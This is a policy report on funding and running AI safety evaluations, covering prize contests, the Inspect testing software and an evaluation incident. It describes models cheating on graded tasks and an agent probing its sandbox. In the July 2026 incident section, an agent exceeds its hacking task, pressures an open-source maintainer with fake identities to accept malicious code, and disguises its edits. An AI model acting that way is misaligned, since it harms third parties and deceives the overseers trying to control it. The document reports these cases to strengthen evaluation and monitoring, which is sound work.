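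A bounty involves more task writers than a contract, so a leak is more likely, but each leak probably does less damage. If 80 people write tasks and each has a 1% chance of leaking one, the chance of at least one leak is about 55%. The institute would lose a task or two, whereas a careless contractor could expose the whole collection. The stronger objection to using a bounty for secret tests is that the institute has to announce what it wants, which reveals the dangers it is looking for.

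### An illustration: £1 million for cyber tests

Suppose AISI has £1 million to spend on tests of hacking ability. All the figures here are invented to show how the choice works.

AISI could award five grants of £200,000, each with a 40% chance of producing a usable suite of tests. That gives an average of two suites, or 60 tasks if each suite contains 30. If the projects succeed or fail independently, there is about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) that all five fail and a 26% chance that exactly one succeeds, so AISI would get fewer than two suites about a third of the time.

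A bounty could pay £8,000 for each accepted task. If reviewing each one costs another £2,000, the budget covers 100 tasks.

With a fixed contract, AISI might pay a security firm £900,000 for 60 tasks and spend £100,000 on writing the specification and checking the work. That would match the average number of tasks from the grants, with much less uncertainty, but the bounty would produce 40 more. Modest changes to the assumptions can reverse the ranking.

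| Assumption | Grants (average) | Bounty | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 60 tasks | 100 tasks | 60 tasks |
| AISI reviews four entries for each one it accepts | 60 | 62 | 60 |
| AISI reviews ten entries for each one it accepts | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| Half of the bounty tasks prove too easy | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Each grant has a 70% chance of success | 105 | 100 | 60 |
| A quarter of the contractor's tasks are unusable and AISI has already paid | 60 | 100 | 45 |

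The cost of reviewing rejected entries matters most for the bounty. AISI pays £2,000 to review each entry, good or bad, so the contract becomes cheaper per task if AISI accepts fewer than about 23% of entries. AISI may also run out of reviewers' time before it runs out of money. If £2,000 pays for 25 hours of a specialist's time, 100 entries would take 2,500 hours, about a year and a half of one person's work.

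The 8% chance of getting nothing from the grants assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently. Five teams using similar methods could all fail for the same reason, such as a new model that solves everything they built. In the extreme case, where all five succeed or fail together, the grants still produce two suites on average, but the chance of getting none rises to 60%. If the five proposals its reviewers liked most were much alike, AISI would therefore do better to fund a more varied set.

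The number of tasks also doesn't show how much evaluators can learn from each one. At AISI's 2024 rates, £8,000 pays for 40 to 80 hours of development. That is enough for a self-contained puzzle, but AISI's Zero Energy network took five months of work. An £8,000 bounty is unlikely to attract work on that scale. A contract fits a large simulated network best, while a bounty suits a varied collection of small challenges, as long as AISI can keep up with the entries. Grants fit best when AISI does not yet know what a good test would look like.

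If AISI chose a contract but doubted the bidders, it could first pay three firms £50,000 each for a few sample tasks and run those on current models. It would then give the main contract to the best firm. With £100,000 set aside for supervision, the remaining £750,000 would buy 50 more tasks at the original price. AISI would get slightly fewer tasks, but it would have seen each firm's work before committing most of the money.

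## What do DARPA's prize challenges show about convening security research?

AISI's bounty paid individuals for single test tasks, but a larger prize can keep whole teams working on one problem for years. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US defence department's research agency, has offered several such prizes since 2004. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, it paid teams to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Also in 2025, AISI backed a much smaller contest in which members of the public tried to make AI agents break their rules.

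### How a government prize works

In a prize challenge, the organiser chooses a measurable goal, opens the contest to anyone eligible, gives every entrant the same test and pays those who do best. GSA's *Prize competitions*, guidance from the agency that handles much of the US government's purchasing, contrasts prizes with contracts, which usually include detailed instructions. Prize rules let entrants choose their own method, so they suit problems with many possible solutions and can attract people from other fields. But only winners get paid, so entrants who fail must cover their own costs.

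In 2010, Congress gave the head of every federal agency a general power to offer prizes. Under the U.S. Code's *Prize competitions*, an agency must secure the money before it announces a prize, and it must also announce how it will choose the winner. The agency's head must approve awards of more than $1 million, and Congress must get 30 days' notice of a prize above $50 million. Judges may not work for an entrant or have a financial interest in one. Entrants keep their inventions unless they agree otherwise in writing.

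CAISI could presumably offer prizes under this law through the Commerce Department. However, only US citizens, permanent residents and organisations based mainly in the United States can win the prize money, which would exclude many foreign evaluators.

The defence department has its own, older power to award prizes, which Congress created in 1999 and gave to DARPA's director. In 2006, Congress transferred it to more senior defence officials. According to the U.S. Code's *Prizes for advanced technology achievements*, the under secretary for research and engineering must approve cash awards above $1 million. The prize can also be a government contract, so a winner can go straight from the contest to paid work. This law has no nationality rule.

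### From a desert race to a hacking tournament

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best covered less than eight miles. DARPA doubled the prize and tried again in October 2005. Five vehicles completed the 132-mile course, and Stanford University's was the fastest. Anyone could see how far a vehicle had gone and how long it had taken, so there was little room to dispute the result.

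DARPA applied the same idea to software in the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ran from 2014 to 2016. In the final on 4 August 2016, seven computers competed all day without human help. Each had to find flaws in a set of programs, repair its own copies and attack its rivals' copies. DARPA (2016) named Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, the winner.

The organisers had written the programs for the contest, to run on a simplified operating system that nobody used outside it. That made scoring easier but limited the practical value of the results. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that later won the AI Cyber Challenge, describes the earlier contest as a proof of concept on "a contrived computer architecture".

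### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Specialists planted flaws in real open-source programs of the kind that hospitals and other critical services depend on, and each competing team built a system to find and repair the flaws.

The organisers cut the field from 42 teams to seven at a semifinal in August 2024, and DARPA (2024) announced $2 million for each finalist. A year later the top three won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. These two rounds account for $22.5 million of the competition's $29.5 million. DARPA had already given the other $7 million to seven small businesses to help them compete.

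The task narrowed over time. lkmidas (2025), a participant, recalls that the organisers first wanted systems that could handle many programming languages. By the semifinal they had settled on C and Java programs, plus the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). They dropped the kernel before the final.

The semifinal also exposed a fault in the rules. A system got credit for a repair only if it had found the flaw itself, which penalised teams that were better at repairing flaws than finding them. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the competition by organisers and members of several teams, the final corrected this by testing each repair against every team's findings. The finalists also had three unscored practice rounds.

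In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours, and their builders could not intervene. They worked through 53 tasks, 48 of which counted. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped fund the contest. Each donated $350,000 in credits for its models, or $50,000 a team, and provided technical support. The contest posed little risk to them because it tested software that other people had written, and it showed what their models could do. Developers would have to do much more for a contest that tested their own models.

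### How the scoring worked

A system proved it had found a flaw by submitting an input that made the program crash or misbehave. To check a repair, the organisers could rebuild the program, run the same input again and confirm that the program still passed its normal tests.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Repair that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
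| Verdict on whether another tool's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Grouping of findings that concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The points reflected how much of a software maintainer's time each submission would save or waste. An immediate submission earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. Inaccuracy also reduced a system's score on each task, by a negligible amount at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50% and 13% at 40%.

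These penalties decided second place. The security company Theori had about 227 points before the accuracy penalty, against 220 for its rival Trail of Bits. Because only 32% of Theori's repairs were correct, the penalty pushed it into third place and cost it $1.5 million.

Even here, automatic checks were not enough. People reviewed the repairs by hand after the final, according to *PatchIsland* (2026). Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two general AI repair tools, then had experts read every repair that passed the automatic checks. The experts rejected 20 of 53 from one tool and 26 of 57 from the other. One faulty repair to an image program stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

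### What the final found

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal, the figures were 37% and 25%. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of those the systems identified. The systems repaired 80% of the flaws they found.

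Results improved strikingly in one year, but not only because of the teams' work. The AI models they used also improved, and the two rounds had different tasks and rules.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, with 11 repairs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, 12 of them repaired, in ten open-source projects. These flaws are better evidence of practical value than the planted ones, because the projects' maintainers had missed them.

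DARPA's cost figure, about $152 per task, needs careful interpretation. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a set of results slides, defines it as the cost of each successful submission of any kind and puts total spending at $359,000. That implies roughly 2,360 successes, so most were probably repeats. One system submitted more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw.

Total spending came to about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws in DARPA's count. The winning system, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, cost about $103,000 to run and produced about 31 correct repairs, or roughly $3,300 each. That figure compares well with many bug bounties, but it excludes up to two years of the team's work.

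Atlantis scored 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because it kept running. Three other teams' systems largely stopped scoring partway through, and two of them may have crashed because one task needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard methods could have placed in the top three if it had run reliably. The contest therefore rewarded dependable engineering at least as much as new ideas. That is reasonable for software meant to run unattended, but an institute that wanted a scientific breakthrough would need a different test.

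### What happened to the systems afterwards

All seven finalists had to release their code, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were still largely unusable outside their original teams more than six months later. The teams had built them for the competition's cloud service, which no longer existed. One of these systems, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and could not examine a new program without that service.

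Chin and colleagues, several of whom belonged to the winning team, wrote software that lets such systems run on an ordinary computer. They moved Atlantis onto it and found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them serious, in eight open-source projects. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, adopted the software in April 2026 (announced in Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*).

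DARPA and ARPA-H had expected some difficulty, so they added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that showed they had put their technology to use in critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*. In February 2026, OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* reported that teams were finding flaws in the Linux kernel and in CUPS, a widely used printing system.

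According to the press release *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (Business Wire, 2026), Theori's subsidiary Xint joined a DARPA bounty programme after the contest and has now won research work on messaging apps. In its application, Xint reported three flaws, found in a one-hour scan, that could crash the Android version of Signal.

The prize helped DARPA find capable suppliers and left a community that is still improving the tools. It is harder to tell how much safer the prize has made software, because general-purpose AI models became much better at finding flaws in early 2026 and might have given maintainers similar help by then without the contest.

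### AISI's contest with Gray Swan

Gray Swan, a security company that runs public attack competitions, held the UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers from Gray Swan, AISI and other organisations, describes the design. Participants chatted with AI agents that had simulated tools, such as a shop or a set of medical records, and tried to make the agents break specific rules. The challenge had 44 scenarios, released in four weekly waves, and used 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

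An AI system judged each attempt within moments, and participants who disagreed could appeal to human experts. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists judges from AISI and CAISI. The prizes rewarded the number of successes, speed and being the first to break a model.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get models to break their rules, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Attempts succeeded against every model in every kind of scenario. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, so developers cannot rely on better models alone to solve the problem. The researchers turned 4,700 of the successful attempts into a benchmark for testing later models.

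The prizes totalled $171,800, or less than $3 for each successful attack. OpenAI was a sponsor alongside AISI, and Gray Swan's *Google DeepMind and Anthropic Join as Agent Red-Teaming Challenge Sponsors* credits Google DeepMind and Anthropic with raising the pool to about $170,000. Developers were therefore helping to pay outsiders to attack their own products, with government experts as referees.

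Several of the models were unreleased at the time, and the institutes' own agreements are not known to have given outsiders access to such models. Participants' access was still limited, because they saw only anonymous agents and could not study a model in depth. The published results rank the models by name, and Anthropic's Claude models were the hardest to break. A poor ranking puts some public pressure on a developer, but the ranking is only approximate. For example, OpenAI's o3 was added after participants had already practiced for weeks.

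The format has proved repeatable. CAISI and AISI helped to analyse another Gray Swan contest, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to break 13 models. NIST reports that they broke all 13 models. In October 2026, Gray Swan opened a $300,000 challenge with several AI developers, according to its *Latest News*.

### Which conditions does AI safety evaluation meet?

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020) lists three conditions as important to a successful prize: the right amount of money, clear and unbiased rules, and proper treatment of intellectual property. DARPA's experience suggests several more, and AI safety evaluation meets only some of them.

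| Condition | AI Cyber Challenge | Contests on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Judges can check a result cheaply | Mostly, with some expert review | Yes for a successful attack, no for a claim of safety |
| Everyone can take the same test | Yes | Only if developers cooperate or the model's weights are public |
| The tasks are new to entrants | Yes, because specialists planted new flaws | Possible, but tasks wear out quickly |
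| Entrants can afford to lose | Partly, thanks to early payments | Usually for individuals, often not for small evaluators |
| Someone is ready to use the results | Not at first | Yes, when a developer can fix the problem |

The biggest difference is that a judge can repeat an attempt that made a model break a rule and see it happen, but can't fully check a claim that the model is safe. That claim covers every request anyone might make, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

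Suppose AISI offered £1 million to the first person who could get a model to explain how to make a particular weapon, and nobody had claimed the money after three months. The unclaimed prize would be some evidence that the model was safe, especially if many skilled people had tried, but it would not be proof. The best attackers might have been busy, or might have found a method and decided it was worth more than £1 million to someone else.

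A prize for the safest model would have a related problem. The organisers would have to score the models on a finite set of attacks, and a developer could train its model to resist those attacks without making it much safer against others. Faulty software repairs similarly stop the known crash without fixing its cause. Experts can notice this by reading a repair of a few lines, but nobody can yet find the equivalent flaw in a model by reading its billions of weights.

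An institute could get closer to DARPA's method by planting the flaws itself. It could train a model to have a hidden flaw, such as giving worse answers whenever a user mentions a certain company, and then pay teams that found it. Scoring would be easy because the judges would know the right answer. AI researchers have already tried exercises like this on a small scale. However, a flaw trained into a model on purpose may be easier to find than one that develops by accident. DARPA could partly check for this because its contest had real flaws alongside the planted ones, but an institute would rarely know what else was wrong with its model.

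### Keeping tests secret

DARPA kept its tasks secret by collecting the teams' finished systems before it sent out the tasks. An institute could use the same approach for dangerous subjects. Teams would submit automated testing tools, and the institute would run them on its own computers against an unreleased model, so the teams would not see the model or the most sensitive results. The model's developer would still have to agree. The tools would also need to work without outside AI services. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge sent questions to commercial models, and a testing tool that did this would reveal the tasks to another developer.

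The tasks also stop being secret once the organisers publish them. DARPA promised to release the flaws it had planted for researchers to study, so future models may train on them. Gray Swan's benchmark is meant to stay private and to add new attacks from later contests.

A test can become too easy even if it never leaks. For example, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models beat AISI's Zero Energy network. A two-year contest built around one fixed test of a model's abilities could be out of date before its final. Short contests with new tasks each time, like Gray Swan's, are better at avoiding this problem, but someone has to keep paying for the tasks.

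### Who pays for the losers?

In the AI Cyber Challenge semifinal, seven of the 42 teams won $2 million each and the other 35 won nothing. If every team had been equally likely to win, each could have expected about $333,000 on average. Losing might force a nonprofit evaluator with ten staff to close, whereas a university can still treat the work as research and training for its students.

Besides the financial cost, competitors faced a risk of burnout over two years, and changing rules and fast-moving AI added to the pressure, according to Zhang and colleagues. Some finalists then scored badly because of a software fault that had little to do with the quality of their ideas.

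DARPA reduced these risks by paying small businesses at the start and finalists at the halfway point, which made the competition partly a grant programme. The payments also made it expensive, as the $29.5 million is nearly three times CAISI's basic annual allocation and more than a third of AISI's average yearly budget.

Gray Swan's contest cost far less, partly because its participants did a lot of work for little or no pay. The prizes would have come to about $86 per participant if split equally. That may be fair to people who enjoy the challenge or want to build a reputation, and a month of part-time attempts would not cause them financial hardship. But professional evaluators cannot make a living from it, so an institute that relied on contests would still need grants or contracts to keep them in business between contests.

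## What does shared testing software give the institutes?

METR, Apollo Research and CAISI all use Inspect, AISI's free software for building and running evaluations. AISI can therefore influence how other teams test models, including teams it has never paid. DARPA had less success with its AI Cyber Challenge, where finalists had to release their code but few outsiders could run it.

### How Inspect runs a test

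Every team that tests models has to send tasks to a model, give it tools, contain what it does with them, score the results and keep a record. AISI released Inspect on 10 May 2024 so that other teams would not have to write their own software for this. In *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), the UK government promised "a consistent approach" to safety evaluations around the world.

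Suppose a tester wants to know how well a model can break into badly protected servers. Using the components in AISI's *Inspect*, the software's documentation, the test would work like this:

1. The tester writes a *dataset*, which is a table of tasks. Each row has an instruction, such as "find the password hidden on this server", and a target, here the password itself.
2. A *solver* puts the task to the model. The simplest solver sends the instruction and collects one reply. In this test, the solver runs the model as an agent that types commands and reads the results, as in the institutes' tests of o1.
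3. The commands run in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that the model can damage without harming the tester's own systems.
4. A *scorer* compares the model's answer with the target. A password either matches or it doesn't. For a long written answer, the tester can have another model do the marking.
5. Inspect saves a *log* of the run, which people can read task by task.

To test a second model, the tester changes one setting and runs everything again. The tasks, tools and marking stay the same, which makes the two scores easier to compare.

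The log matters because a score doesn't show how the model earned it. CAISI built a tool that used an AI model to search the logs of its old agent evaluations, and people then checked what it found. NIST reports several examples of models cheating, either by obtaining the solution or by exploiting the marking. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations. Without the logs, many of these runs would have looked like ordinary successes. Outsiders can make the same check only if the tester shares the logs, which Inspect does not require.

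### From 400 attempts to one score

Models do not behave identically every time, so testers usually run each task more than once. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 hacking tasks and runs each one four times, with these invented results:

| Tasks | Successful runs per task | Average score per task |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The model succeeded in 200 of 400 runs, so its score is 50%. The tester also wants to know how far that score might have differed with a different 100 tasks of the same kind. The usual measure is the *standard error*, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

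Eighty of the tasks have scores 0.5 away from the average, and the other 20 match it. The squared differences add up to 20 (80 × 0.25). Dividing by 99, one less than the number of tasks, gives 0.202, and the square root of that is a standard deviation of about 0.45. Dividing the standard deviation by 10, the square root of the number of tasks, gives a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 41% to 59%.

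When a model always solves a task, a fourth success on it is almost no evidence of how the model would do on a different task. Treating the 400 runs (four on each of 100 tasks) as 400 separate tasks would therefore understate the uncertainty. The standard error would be only 2.5 points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400), and the interval would shrink to between 45% and 55%.

Inspect avoids this mistake by default. According to AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, the software averages the runs of each task into one score, then calculates the standard error from those scores. If a tester switches the averaging off, some measures will count every run separately.

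Repeated runs still help a little. In this example, one run per task would give a standard error of about 5 points, and the other 300 runs reduce it by only half a point. Running 400 different tasks once each would halve the 5-point error. That is one reason institutes spend money on new tasks instead of running the old ones more often.

The tasks also have to differ from one another. If a supplier had delivered 20 ideas in five near-identical versions each, and the model did equally well on all five versions of each idea, the true standard error would be about 10 points. Inspect can calculate this too, but only if the tester specifies which tasks belong together.

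The same 400 runs could also produce quite different headline scores. The model solved 60% of the tasks at least once, 50% on average and 40% every time. Someone worried about a patient attacker might care most about the 60%, while a company wanting a dependable assistant would care about the 40%. CAISI's two scores for o1 on Cybench differed for the same reason.

If a model failed all 100 tasks in a test, the standard error would be zero because every task score would be the same. That would suggest the tester was certain that the model could never succeed. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, AISI recommends calculating a Wilson interval instead, which here would run from zero to about 3.7%. A 3% success rate could matter a lot if an attacker could make thousands of attempts.

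### Who uses Inspect

Apollo Research provides the most convincing evidence that Inspect is useful, because it switched despite significant drawbacks. It already had its own software, on which it had run tens of thousands of samples. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, it said that moving its old evaluations might take weeks and introduce new bugs. It would also lose control over design decisions and might wait longer for new features.

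Apollo switched anyway after a three-month trial. Converting its tests into partners' software had been "quite painful", and it expected AISI to build features that would have taken Apollo months. Inspect's developers also helped persuade it, as they often answered complex questions within hours and had many requested features ready the next morning.

AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists Hawk, a platform that METR built on top of Inspect to run evaluations on rented cloud computers. A METR engineer calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. The quotation appears in an AISI announcement, so it is partly advertising, but METR is unlikely to have built a platform on software it did not use.

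CAISI used the agent that comes with Inspect when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST. AISI says other government institutions have also adopted Inspect but does not name them.

There is less evidence about developers' use of Inspect. AISI's list of Inspect extensions includes Anthropic's Petri, a framework for testing how well models are aligned, and Transluce's Docent. Petri's inclusion shows that Anthropic has built at least one research tool for Inspect, but not that it uses Inspect when deciding whether to release a model.

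### Ready-made tests and a manual

A team that adopts Inspect also gets ready-made tests, which most teams would need a long time to write themselves. AISI released a shared collection, Inspect Evals, in November 2024 with dozens of evaluations. By June 2026 it had more than 200, covering subjects such as programming, reasoning, knowledge and behaviour.

The tests vary widely in precision. AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue, lists 26 samples for AgentBench and 225 for Aider Polyglot, a programming test. For a model that gets half the answers right, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points on AgentBench and 3 on Aider Polyglot. The collection is also built on open benchmarks, so a model may have seen some of the questions in training. It is better for learning how to evaluate models and for checking a new testing set-up than for deciding whether an unreleased model is dangerous.

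Besides software and tests, a team running a serious evaluation needs somewhere safe to run untrusted code, a way to control spending on commercial models, and enough computing power to host large open-weight ones. AISI published its own solutions in June 2026 as the Engineering Playbook, a guide with links to code where AISI has released it. The guide has five parts, called Evaluate, Isolate, Connect, Run and Scale, and a team can adopt one without the others. AISI describes organisations that follow all five as "building their own AISI".

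Shared testing software could save a small institute or a new nonprofit months of engineering and some expensive mistakes. It does not supply computers or specialists, which usually cost more than the software.

### Comparing results across countries

Governments also have reason to share tools because they would like to rely on each other's tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

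Members of the network have exchanged advice and tested models together. In a joint exercise that AISI reported in July 2025, they worked on methods for testing agents, using tasks that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The network published a list of key practices and open questions in early 2026, and completed its first best-practice guidance in time for a meeting in Seoul that July. AISI presented the Engineering Playbook at that meeting, so the network also gives it an audience for its own methods.

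Results from the same software are not necessarily comparable. Agents often do better when they can work for longer, so testers have to decide how much text a model may read and write before they stop it. AISI found in 2026 that raising these limits changed how capable models appeared, how hard a task they could solve and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. If Japan's institute allowed a model twice as much text as Canada's did, the two could get different scores on the same tasks in the same software without either making a mistake.

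Institutes can deal with this by publishing their settings. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it disclosed a budget of 1 million "weighted tokens" (a measure of the text a model processes) for two tests and 500,000 for a third. It also checked its set-up by reproducing a score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, a science test. Another institute could use the same budgets and check its own set-up in the same way before comparing other results.

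According to NIST's summary, its publication AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model when they analyse their results. In the example above, the wider interval is right for someone asking about hacking tasks in general, but someone who cared only about those 100 tasks would need a different calculation, in which the repeated runs would count for more.

### NIST's platform and the uplift guide

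*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. The government supplies the data for this platform, whereas AISI's Inspect lets testers write or choose their own questions.

NIST's unpublished test questions are harder to game than public ones, and they produce comparable scores across models. But outsiders can't easily check the questions for mistakes, and a team with an unusual concern can't add its own test. Inspect makes both possible, though its tests are easier to game and its results are harder to compare. Evaluators could combine the two by using Inspect to explore new risks and NIST's data to confirm how models compare on established ones.

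CAISI's draft guide on uplift covers how to measure how much a model helps a person, which neither kind of software can do alone. Researchers usually have to study people, who are slower and more expensive to test than models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened the draft to comment on 24 November.

Suppose 30 novices attempt a laboratory procedure with a model's help and 12 succeed, while another 30 attempt it without help and 6 succeed. The success rate is 40% with the model and 20% without it, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +43 percentage points, so the model might have made no difference. A developer could correctly report that the study found no statistically significant uplift, and a critic could correctly report that the success rate doubled.

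A common method could settle some of these arguments before anyone sees the results, for example by setting a minimum number of participants or requiring researchers to state what size of effect would worry them. Institutes are well placed to propose such rules, since a developer that wrote its own would have a stake in the results.

### How a free tool becomes a standard

Inspect influences researchers mainly by making one way of working easier than the others. A researcher who starts with it gets AISI's separation of tasks, solvers and scorers, its standard measures and its log format without having to choose them. Researchers who change jobs take those habits with them. Apollo wrote that it hoped the field would settle on Inspect as the default way to share tests, and Inspect becomes more useful to each new team as more teams adopt it.

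Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the standard software for public bodies, nonprofits, assurance firms and developers. They argue that this would lower costs for new firms and give AISI a lasting role in shaping the field, provided the government keeps paying for it. They also see an advantage for British firms, which could hire people already trained on the software and work with the team that improves it.

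AISI's ambitions now extend beyond software. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which it published on 12 October 2026, sets out its plan to work with companies on practices that could later inform formal technical standards. The paper argues that rapid progress has outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while developers are still building their models. It also says AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

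A voluntary practice can become hard to avoid if large customers ask for it. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, to help evaluate AI during procurement. If such a buyer asked every supplier for results from a particular test, a company that wanted the contract would have to run the test even if CAISI did not require it.

### One tool, one mistake

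Teams that share software can also share its faults. A recent AISI list of corrections to Inspect includes a fix for multiple-choice questions in which a blank option shifted the answer letters. If the correct answer shifted from C to B, the software could mark a right answer wrong. Ten teams using the faulty version might then report the same low score and take their agreement as confirmation.

Default settings can have similar effects without any fault in the code. Under AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a model normally gets zero for a wrong answer, a badly formatted one or a refusal that the scorer detects. Suppose a model solves 45 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 25 and refuses 30. Its score is 45%, but it solved 64% of the tasks it attempted. The lower figure is reasonable for judging what an ordinary user could get from the model, but misleading for judging how dangerous the model might become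 once someone got past its refusals. Inspect can label missing answers separately, but its usual averaging removes the label before calculating the score.

Testers can also introduce errors that the software does not catch. AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* warns contributors to the shared collection against storing scores in a field that Inspect does not average over repeated runs. A test with this error still produces a plausible but incorrect number.

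Open code makes such problems easier to find, and more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect. Private software also has bugs, and fewer people look for them. But an important finding is still worth checking with separate software, or at least by reading the logs closely, because running Inspect again would repeat the error.

Inspect gives AISI less control than a grant does. AISI can stop paying a research team that misses its milestones, but it can't take back software it has released under an open licence. A developer can run AISI's tests, keep the logs private and ignore the scores.

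JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, is now a founder of Meridian Labs, a separate organisation that has produced several of the software's main extensions. This makes Inspect less vulnerable to a cut in AISI's budget, but it also means AISI shares influence over the tool with people outside government.

### What went wrong in July 2026

On 28 July, five weeks after AISI published the playbook's advice on safe testing, its security team noticed data leaving a research system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent in a hacking test had been acting against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes the incident in unusual detail.

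AISI had been comparing two practice networks, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Across ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

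Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included such actions. That figure is a poor guide to how often the model would behave this way elsewhere, partly because the conditions were unusual and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with offers to work with other agents on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Treating the 43 runs as separate evidence would therefore be a version of the 400-task mistake.

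None of the causes AISI identified was a fault in Inspect. Some instructions were wrong and led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. Nobody had told it to leave real people alone. AISI had also judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

In March AISI had published a test of whether agents could break out of sandboxes, and in April it reported that an agent inside one had worked out AISI's name and identified a member of staff. But the agents in July did not need to break out, because AISI had left the internet connection open. Its own guidelines already recommended fitting the sandbox to the test, and it used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. The main lesson is therefore more about applying existing knowledge to a routine test than about filling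 gaps in that knowledge.

### What AISI changed, and whether others should still listen

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes:

- It would build finer controls on internet access, and staff would have to justify granting any.
- It would monitor tests as they ran, so that it could block a forbidden action immediately.
- It would design tests on the assumption that a capable model might exceed its instructions, and check that the intended solution worked.

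AISI said it had made these changes by 1 October with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, as one phase of continuing work. The second change matters most because, although AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July.

*Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that a clearer prompt might prevent one particular deception, but that no wording would work universally. Controls that do not depend on the model's understanding are therefore safer.

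The incident damages AISI's claim to be a model of good practice, since it had just published a guide that covered isolating tests. But other testers were having similar trouble. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 4 August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models exceeded the intended limits, and it called for closer cooperation. Schneier said testing was still essential and that AISI was "doing great work".

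AISI also published findings from the failure that other evaluators could use. It explained the causes, and in September it released results from a new simulation of the same kind of attack, in which GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In October AISI published a further study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Developers worried about their own agents can learn more from these findings than from general advice to be careful, and AISI would have deserved much less trust if it had hidden the incident.

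AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. METR builds its evaluations on AISI's software but doesn't need AISI's permission to keep using it, so METR should be free to criticise AISI. METR could also test the new monitoring directly by planting 50 forbidden actions among ordinary test runs without telling the monitoring team, then publishing how many the system blocked and how long it took.

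## Do developers cooperate because they expect a law?

No law requires a developer to show AISI or CAISI an unreleased model, but developers know that the UK or the US could pass one. Political scientists call the influence of a possible law or government order on voluntary behaviour the *shadow of hierarchy*. If developers cooperate mainly because they fear a law, the institutes could lose access just because a bill stalls.

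### Bargaining under a threat
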